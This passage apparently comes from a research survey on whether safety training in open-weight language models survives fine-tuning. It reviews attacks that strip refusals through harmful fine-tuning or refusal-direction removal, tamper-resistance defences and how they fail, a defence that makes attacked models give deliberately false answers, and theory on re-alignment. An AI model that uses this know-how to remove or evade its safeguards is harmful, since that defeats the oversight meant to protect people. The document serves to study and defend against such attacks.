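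The rise in all 72 cases is weak evidence, since the smallest was only 0.022 and each run used a single random seed. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. In most runs, the defended model became harmful during the first epoch, over the same range of training as the undefended one, so many of the defences didn't even delay the change much. The experiment can't show how short a successful attack could be, because the early checkpoints came while the learning rate was still rising.

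The attack used one dataset, and the team had used the same 600 questions to choose settings for four of the defences. Still, *TamperBench* reached a similar conclusion after varying the attack's settings rather than its length.

### Scrambling harmful representations

None of the six defences works by removing information. The best-known method of that kind, RepNoise, has an objective with three parts, which Li and colleagues describe and which one can write as

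$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta)$$

Here *L*_keep preserves performance on harmless tasks, and the minus sign makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. *R* measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. If the activations carry no usable information about harmful content, an attacker should have none to use in further fine-tuning.

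The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), reported that running the defence for more epochs produced a model that was easy to attack, so even the defender's own extra training can weaken the defence. The number of training examples also had a major effect on the quality of the defence.

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples. Early in the attack, the defended model gave fewer harmful answers than an undefended one. After about 400 steps, its loss on harmful text had fallen to a level similar to the undefended model's, and it eventually gave as many harmful answers too. The researchers attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which RepNoise leaves intact.

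A second explanation comes from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), which plotted the gradients from harmful and harmless batches. RepNoise had scattered the harmful gradients at random without separating them from the harmless ones. Random scatter tends to average out over many batches. If the noise in each batch were ten times as large as the useful signal, averaging 100 batches would reduce it to the size of the signal, and averaging 2,500 would reduce it to a fifth of that. This would explain why RepNoise slows an attack at first and then fails, although plots of gradients can't show that this is the cause.

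Both teams were promoting a rival defence, but Zloczower and colleagues cite independent work in which changing only the random seed or the training software overturned the original conclusions about RepNoise and TAR.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

Self-destruction defences accept that the attacker will train and try to make the result worthless. SEAM, Wang and colleagues' method, does this through the gradients. If *g_a* is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g_b* the gradient on harmless ones, SEAM minimises

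$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term makes the model worse at harmful answers, so an attack takes more steps. The second trains refusals. The third pushes the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses in opposite directions. Suppose *g_a* is (3, 4) and *g_b* is (−4, −3), which gives a cosine of −0.96. A training step of size 0.01 on harmful data then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 but raises the harmless loss by about 0.24, so the attack also makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

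In one test on Llama-2-7B, the attack used kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on. The table shows the model's harmfulness score from a classifier and the model's average accuracy on four general benchmarks, both in per cent, at increasing attack learning rates.

| Attack strength | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
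| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model kept its accuracy under every attack, so the collapse comes from the defence. When the team left out the gradient term, accuracy stayed high after the attack, which suggests that this term causes the collapse.

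CTRAP uses the same simulated step as Booster but trains for a different outcome. If *h*(θ) is again the loss on harmful answers, it minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla h(\theta)\big)$$

where *L*_collapse is low when the model answers ordinary dialogue with nothing but the word "error". After training on 500 harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 11.3% of test prompts with CTRAP and 65.5% without it. Accuracy on three harmless fine-tuning tasks hardly changed. One part of the evidence is confusing, because Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises as the trap springs, when by their own definition a collapsing model should make it fall. Their sample answer does break down into a string of "error", though.

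*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes a much simpler approach, using SFT to make a model answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject, such as a biography of J.K. Rowling in reply to a question about bullying. Harmful training then has to make these good answers less likely, which is meant to damage the model's ability to write good answers in general. After training on a hundred harmful examples, none of the defended Llama-2-7B-chat's answers got the worst harm grade, compared with 80.0% of the undefended model's. The defended model's MMLU score fell from 47.0 to 29.3 after harmful training but rose to 49.1 after harmless training.

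The table of benchmark scores for SDD omits an undefended model given the same harmful training. Wang and colleagues' undefended Llama barely lost accuracy in their attacks, so SDD probably did cause the fall in scores. However, the mathematical argument for this effect doesn't work as written. It relies on the attack lowering a probability under the ideal final model, which training can't change. It is also unclear why unlearning fluent answers to harmful requests should spoil the answers to harmless ones.

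After the longer attacks on Llama 3.1, the models defended with CTRAP and SDD were about as harmful as the undefended model. On Zephyr, the CTRAP model lost some ability but was nowhere near collapse. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test SEAM, the method with the best-controlled evidence of collapse. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker can get harmful answers without any fine-tuning from models defended with TAR or SEAM.

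Wang and colleagues also say that a SEAM model is extremely hard to restore once it has self-destructed, which they count as a strength. But a firm that had trained on harmful data by accident would have to start again from the released model. This risk may be modest when the contamination is small. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset, SEAM kept the harmfulness score at 9.5% and accuracy at 50.8%.

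### False answers in place of refusals

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes attackers will remove refusals and tries to control what they get afterwards. The defended model behaves normally at release. Once someone edits the refusals out of its weights, it answers hazardous requests fluently but often gets a critical detail wrong. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

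To tie this behaviour to the attack, the training simulates removing the refusal direction while the model learns to give false answers. Separate losses keep the unattacked model refusing as before. Russinovich first tested the idea with a harmless marker phrase on Qwen3-14B. After training under the simulated attack, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of answers before the attack and 0.14% after it.

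Seven of eight models met the study's criteria. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. That is 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. The usual measures would miss this because the false answers are detailed and compliant, so a judge that grades only compliance would count the attack as a near-total success.

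Further training weakens the defence, but unevenly. On the attacked Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on harmless scientific text cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83.4% to 60.3%, and ten times as much training cut it to 42.4%. In an attacked model without the defence, the share was 20.4%. The proportion of critical details that the model got right stayed at about 16%, against 52% without the defence, so the answers had become vaguer rather than more accurate. Training on hazardous answers from another model weakened the defence more, cutting the share of fatally flawed answers to 29.5%, but an attacker who has such a source depends less on the defended model.

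The method has other weaknesses. An attacker who sampled many answers could still assemble a fully usable one for 8.3% of the prompts tested on Qwen3-14B, and for 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Jailbreak prompts don't trigger the false answers. A wrong answer may also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' wrong outputs. Innocent users of a modified copy would also get confident false answers, which is a serious objection to shipping such a model without telling anyone.

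### When harmless training is enough

A determined attacker may never target a repaired model, and it is much more likely that a firm will fine-tune it on ordinary data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because its Llama model began without refusals. The team took a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal direction someone had removed, and trained it to be safe again without using any examples of refusals.

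At each step, the model wrote its own answers, probes scored its activations for harmfulness, and training pushed the activations towards the harmless side. This worked when the team kept updating the probes, but with fixed probes the model shifted its activations past their threshold and kept complying. The best version, which used sixteen probes, lowered the StrongREJECT score on 40 hazardous requests from 0.76 to 0.05. It resisted two kinds of jailbreak, and removing its refusal direction a second time barely raised the score.

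The team then fine-tuned this model and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 400 conversations, varying the share that were harmful. A newer version of the judge scored these answers, so the starting figure differs slightly.

| Average StrongREJECT score | Before | Harmless only | 20% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
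| Model made safe with probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Two models looked equally safe, but after further fine-tuning on harmless data, the original model stayed safe and the probe-trained one did not. Three other probe-trained versions also lost their safety. When the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, the original model lost its advantage, so its safety training was durable only against harmless fine-tuning.

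The probe-trained model became more harmful after training on only harmless data than after training on any of the mixtures. This suggests that the model had kept its ability to comply with harmful requests, and that training on ordinary conversations was enough to make it comply again.

The team suggests, but did not test, that later training easily overrides the small LoRA update that made the model safe. How the models avoided harmful answers may also matter. At most 1% of the probe-trained models' answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. More often, the models produced garbled text or reinterpreted the request, as when one answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Training on clear, relevant answers works directly against both habits, but it need not weaken plain refusal, because harmless conversations contain few requests that call for one.

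If so, refusals restored by SFT might last longer, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to undo refusals that SFT had added or strengthened. Shang and colleagues' newly safety-trained base model lost much less of its refusal behavior when fine-tuned on school mathematics, but in Cao and colleagues' models, training on mathematics also weakened refusals less than training on general instructions did.

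Neither of those models had been repaired. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* did repair models repeatedly, but the training between repairs was always harmful. A direct test would be to damage one model, repair separate copies with refusals, distillation and probes, and then train all of them and the original on the same harmless data. A low attack success rate right after a repair can't replace that test, because the probe-trained model also had a low rate at that stage.

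Until someone runs that test, a firm that holds the weights can keep its repair examples and repeat the repair whenever the refusal rate drops. A developer who releases a repaired model can recommend the same to people who download it but can't require it.

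## Arguments that re-alignment has a fundamental limit

Some researchers think that repeating the repair whenever refusals drop is not enough, because the way language models learn sets a limit on re-alignment that no method can overcome. People in this debate tend to confuse three claims. The restoration claim is that further training can't make a damaged model refuse again. The certification claim is that nobody can guarantee that a repaired model will refuse every harmful request. The permanence claim is that nobody can stop later training from removing the restored refusals.

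The claim that re-alignment cannot restore refusal is false as a general rule, because Zhang and colleagues' repair with a single refusal example and Guo and colleagues' distillation both returned some badly damaged models to roughly their original refusal rate. Some repairs fail after heavy damage, but one method's failure doesn't show that every method would fail. The convergence theorem for one-example repair doesn't prove that refusal can always be restored either, since it covers only the example itself.

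### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a language model to a spring that returns to its old shape. Suppose a developer aligns a model *p*₀ on a dataset *D_a* and gets *p*₁. "Inverse alignment" means training *p*₁ on a much smaller dataset *D_b* to get a model *p*₀′ that behaves almost like the one before alignment:

$$\rho(p_0', p_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad |D_b| \ll |D_a|$$

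where ρ measures how differently two models behave. Alignment is "elastic" if some simple procedure and some small dataset can do this. The definition requires only that such a dataset exists, which the ten-example attacks had more or less established. But Ji and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour under further fine-tuning in general.

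Their argument for this treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a piece of text the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and text with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the code. Ji and colleagues then assume that the trained model is the best code for all of its training data at once, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size:

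$$p_D = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the alignment data and *D*₃ a little later fine-tuning data, with *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| very large and *l* = |*D*₃|/|*D*₂| very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as fast. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because the same pull stretches the stiffer one less.

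The theorem's assumption of joint training is a serious weakness. Suppose the pretraining data contain 990 compliant answers to harmful requests and the alignment data contain 10 refusals. A model that weighted all 1,000 examples equally would refuse 1% of the time. Real safety-trained models refuse most such requests, because the safety training came last and training order matters. The theorem is meant to explain why these models stop refusing, but the model it describes never refused reliably.

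The theorem also gets a direction wrong. Ji and colleagues derive that γ₁ and γ₂ both move the same way as *l* grows, and they take this to mean that compression gets worse for both datasets. But before any later data arrive, the model is by assumption the best possible code for *D*₁ and *D*₂ together. Near a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total code length the same to first order, so if the code for one dataset gets longer, the code for the other must get shorter:

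$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = 0 \quad \text{at } l = 0$$

The published proof leaves this out because it drops a small term that matters. The sizes of the two changes are still inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets, as Ji and colleagues say. However, for the unrelated datasets they assume, the model compresses the pretraining data slightly worse and the alignment data slightly better. The proof also requires every dataset to follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

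The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the main one, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews in one version, safe answers in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started with higher scores, which fell faster before levelling off. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. One explanation is that a well-trained model gives bad examples a lower probability, which makes the weight updates larger, and that a higher score has further to fall. This is simpler than the other possibility, a pull back towards the pretraining behaviour.

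In another experiment, they saved a checkpoint after each third of a fine-tuning run and trained the checkpoints on each other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the later checkpoint reached a lower loss on the earlier one's answers than the earlier one did on the later one's. The gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints may also simply have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss.

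### What a damaged model would revert to

If models do revert to their pretraining behaviour, a harmfully fine-tuned model should become somewhat safer, because harmful fine-tuning can make a model more harmful than its pretrained base. In tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, while the chat model did so for 88.9% after harmful fine-tuning. Elasticity would pull the fine-tuned model back towards 68.6%, but would then resist any further reduction towards the chat model's original 1.5%.

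The argument from volume also counts against harmful training. A hundred harmful examples are far fewer than most developers use for safety training, so their effect should be even less durable. Ji and colleagues' own results support this, since the models were also elastic when the order was reversed on film reviews, with bad examples first and good ones second. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single examples, proposing that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions do most to trigger the reversion.

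Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach a two-sided result from the training equations. In the simplest case, each answer is one token, and training on a token changes only that token's own score. Let *q* be the probability of refusing, *a* the model's distribution over refusals, *b* its distribution over harmful answers, and *t* the distribution of the training answers. One small step of SFT with learning rate η changes the log-odds of refusing by η(*R* + *D*), where

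$$R = -q\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-q)\sum_i b_i^2, \qquad D = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,t_i$$

*R* is the "rebound" and *D* the "drive" from the training data. Suppose the model has only one way to refuse and four equally likely harmful answers.

| Refusal rate at start | Training data | Rebound | Drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | The four harmful answers | −0.875 | −0.25 | −1.125 |
| 2% | The refusal | +0.225 | +1.00 | +1.225 |

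The rebound pushes against refusal in the safe model and toward it in the damaged one, and the repair gets a slightly stronger total push than the attack did. Both terms affect a model only while it is being trained. The rebound is larger when the answers are less varied. With two equally likely refusals instead of one, it would shrink from −0.875 to −0.425 in the safe model, which is a reason to include varied refusals in a repair.

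Huang and colleagues also found that models re-aligned faster than they had first aligned, in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment. Their theory assumes that the effect one training example has on others stays fairly stable, which is more plausible over short runs than long ones. Still, faster re-alignment is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to restoring refusals.

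### The geometry of alignment collapse

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals may not survive later training on an unrelated task, because that training can start out harmless and then curve towards the directions in weight space that matter for safety. This challenges the view that such training should barely touch those directions because they are few and a model has billions of weights. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion mattered, a random update would on average have only one eight-millionth of its squared length in them.

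They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. After a small change Δθ to the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, the measure of sensitivity that *When Safety Routing Breaks* applied to refusals. The sensitive subspace consists of the directions where *F* is largest. If *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of training and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, then after training for a time *t* the weights have moved by

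$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is the bend in the path training takes. Springer and colleagues assume that nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions, that the part of *g* in those directions is at most a small number ε, and that the bend towards them, weighted by sensitivity, is at least γ. They call the last assumption curvature coupling.

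A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows the effect. Suppose only *y* affects safety, with a safety loss of 4*y*², and the new task's loss is −*x* + *xy*. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient of the task loss is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only *x*. But as *x* grows, lowering *y* also reduces the task loss, so training starts to change *y* too. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about −*t*²/2, which makes the safety loss about *t*⁴.

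In general, the sensitive part of the movement is at least about γ*t*²/2, and squaring it gives

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}, \qquad \frac{\gamma^2 (2t)^4}{8} = 16 \cdot \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the bound by 16. The actual loss does not have to grow 16-fold, because it may already be well above the bound.

This result covers only early training, up to a time *t*₀ that the theorem doesn't specify. After *t*₀, the expansion around the starting weights may no longer hold, so the theorem doesn't imply that safety keeps falling until none is left. The result also doesn't apply at the very start unless ε is zero, because the bend must first outweigh any small initial movement in the sensitive directions, which could have the opposite sign. This happens only when *t* exceeds roughly 2ε√λ/γ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *F*. The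 theorem doesn't guarantee that this time comes before *t*₀.

The proof also has a gap. Its formula for the safety loss omits a remainder that can be as large as a constant times *t*³, and the proof subtracts this remainder from a bound proportional to *t*⁴. When *t* is 0.01, *t*³ is a hundred times *t*⁴, so the remainder can cancel the entire bound. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, but the theorem doesn't assume a quadratic loss. Harmless training could plausibly damage refusals through curvature, but the published proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law.

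Springer and colleagues didn't test that law in their experiments either, because they didn't track safety over training time, and calculating the bend for a real model took too much computation. They did find that a few directions dominated the Fisher matrix, but they estimated the matrix from 100 safe answers, after reducing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. If each answer supplies one gradient, as in their definition, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, which guarantees some of that concentration.

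They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and graded the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average scores for four of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
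| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful and that the damage is unavoidable. But the Llama model was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics than before. A score for how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA.

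The theorem isn't specific to safety. It would also describe how harmless training erodes a damaged model's compliance with harmful requests, if the "ideal answers" were harmful ones and training started from that model. Repair also has an advantage because training on refusals pushes the model directly along the directions that matter for refusing. The movement therefore grows in proportion to *t* from the first step, instead of depending on a *t*² term that has to build up.

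### Why open weights rule out permanence

The strongest argument against permanence needs no theorem about learning. Refusal is a product of the weights, and whoever holds the weights can change them. A defence can make some kinds of training less effective, but it can't stop the owner from training for longer, using different data or replacing the weights altogether. If *C* is the cost of getting a model that gives the harmful help someone wants, then

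$$C \le \min\left(C_{\text{retrain}},\; C_{\text{other}},\; C_{\text{scratch}}\right)$$

where the three costs are those of retraining the defended model, adapting a less protected one and building a new one. A defence raises only the first. Once that cost exceeds either of the others, strengthening the defence further gains nothing against a well-informed attacker.

This argument doesn't limit how expensive retraining can become. Raising the cost from $20 to $20,000 would deter many people, though not a government. The erosion experiments show that current defences often add little, but they don't show that better defences are impossible. The argument also favours the defender, since an owner who wants refusals back can always train the model again.

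### What certification would require

Certifying a repaired model is far beyond current methods, though none of these arguments shows that it is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a test can sample only a few. Conditional misalignment shows that a model can behave well on the sampled prompts and badly on others. A mathematical proof could in principle cover untested prompts, but it would need an exact definition of a harmful request, which no one has. A proof can more realistically cover a bounded change, such as any shift of a certain size in a model's activations.

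Certifying the training data instead wouldn't solve the problem. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that screening examples one at a time can't reliably prevent misuse, because individually harmless examples can be harmful in combination. However, the original safety-trained model didn't have a certificate either, so the lack of one isn't specific to repair.

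### Removing the knowledge instead

One reply to the retraining argument is that developers rely too much on refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still contain the information, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. If the model never learned the information, the attacker also has to supply it.

The effects of filtering pretraining data seem to last much longer than those of refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas ten harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals. The first figure concerns knowledge and the second willingness to answer, so they measure different things, but the gap is very large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language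 Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

Actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining, as well as filtering it out of the data, can make it harder for an attacker to teach the model that knowledge later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on medical knowledge in *DETER*. They filtered it out of the pretraining data and, between ordinary training steps, also trained the model to predict medical text worse. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss as after filtering alone. The method therefore forces an attacker to do more training, but doesn't prevent them from teaching the model knowledge it never acquired. Stronger suppression also reduced the model's performance on the data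 its developer wanted to keep, although this trade-off improved with model size.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a more limited version on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model had become better at exploiting software flaws as a by-product of broader training. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. On its test of exploiting real flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the gain over K3.

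This is weak evidence about filtering pretraining data, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. The model therefore still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The comparison also measures ability at release, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would be needed to recover the missing 9.5 points. It does suggest that some dangerous abilities are harder to filter out than others. Knowledge about particular pathogens comes from a fairly distinct body of text, whereas finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

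Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from legitimate users too, whereas a developer can relax a model's refusals for vetted users. Doctors need medical knowledge, for example, and Moonshot argues that open models help security teams audit old code. Filtering also doesn't prevent harms that require no special knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive business email can write a fraudulent one, so it still needs to refuse requests for fraud. A model with a search tool may also be able to look up what was filtered out.

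Filtering harmful knowledge out of the pretraining data usually comes too late for a model that already exists, because the model would have to be pretrained again. A firm that has adopted someone else's damaged model can't afford that, and Ji and colleagues consider cleaning the pretraining data too expensive even for developers. Making the finished model unlearn the knowledge is cheaper, but Glarou and Jaggi report that further fine-tuning can rapidly undo the unlearning.
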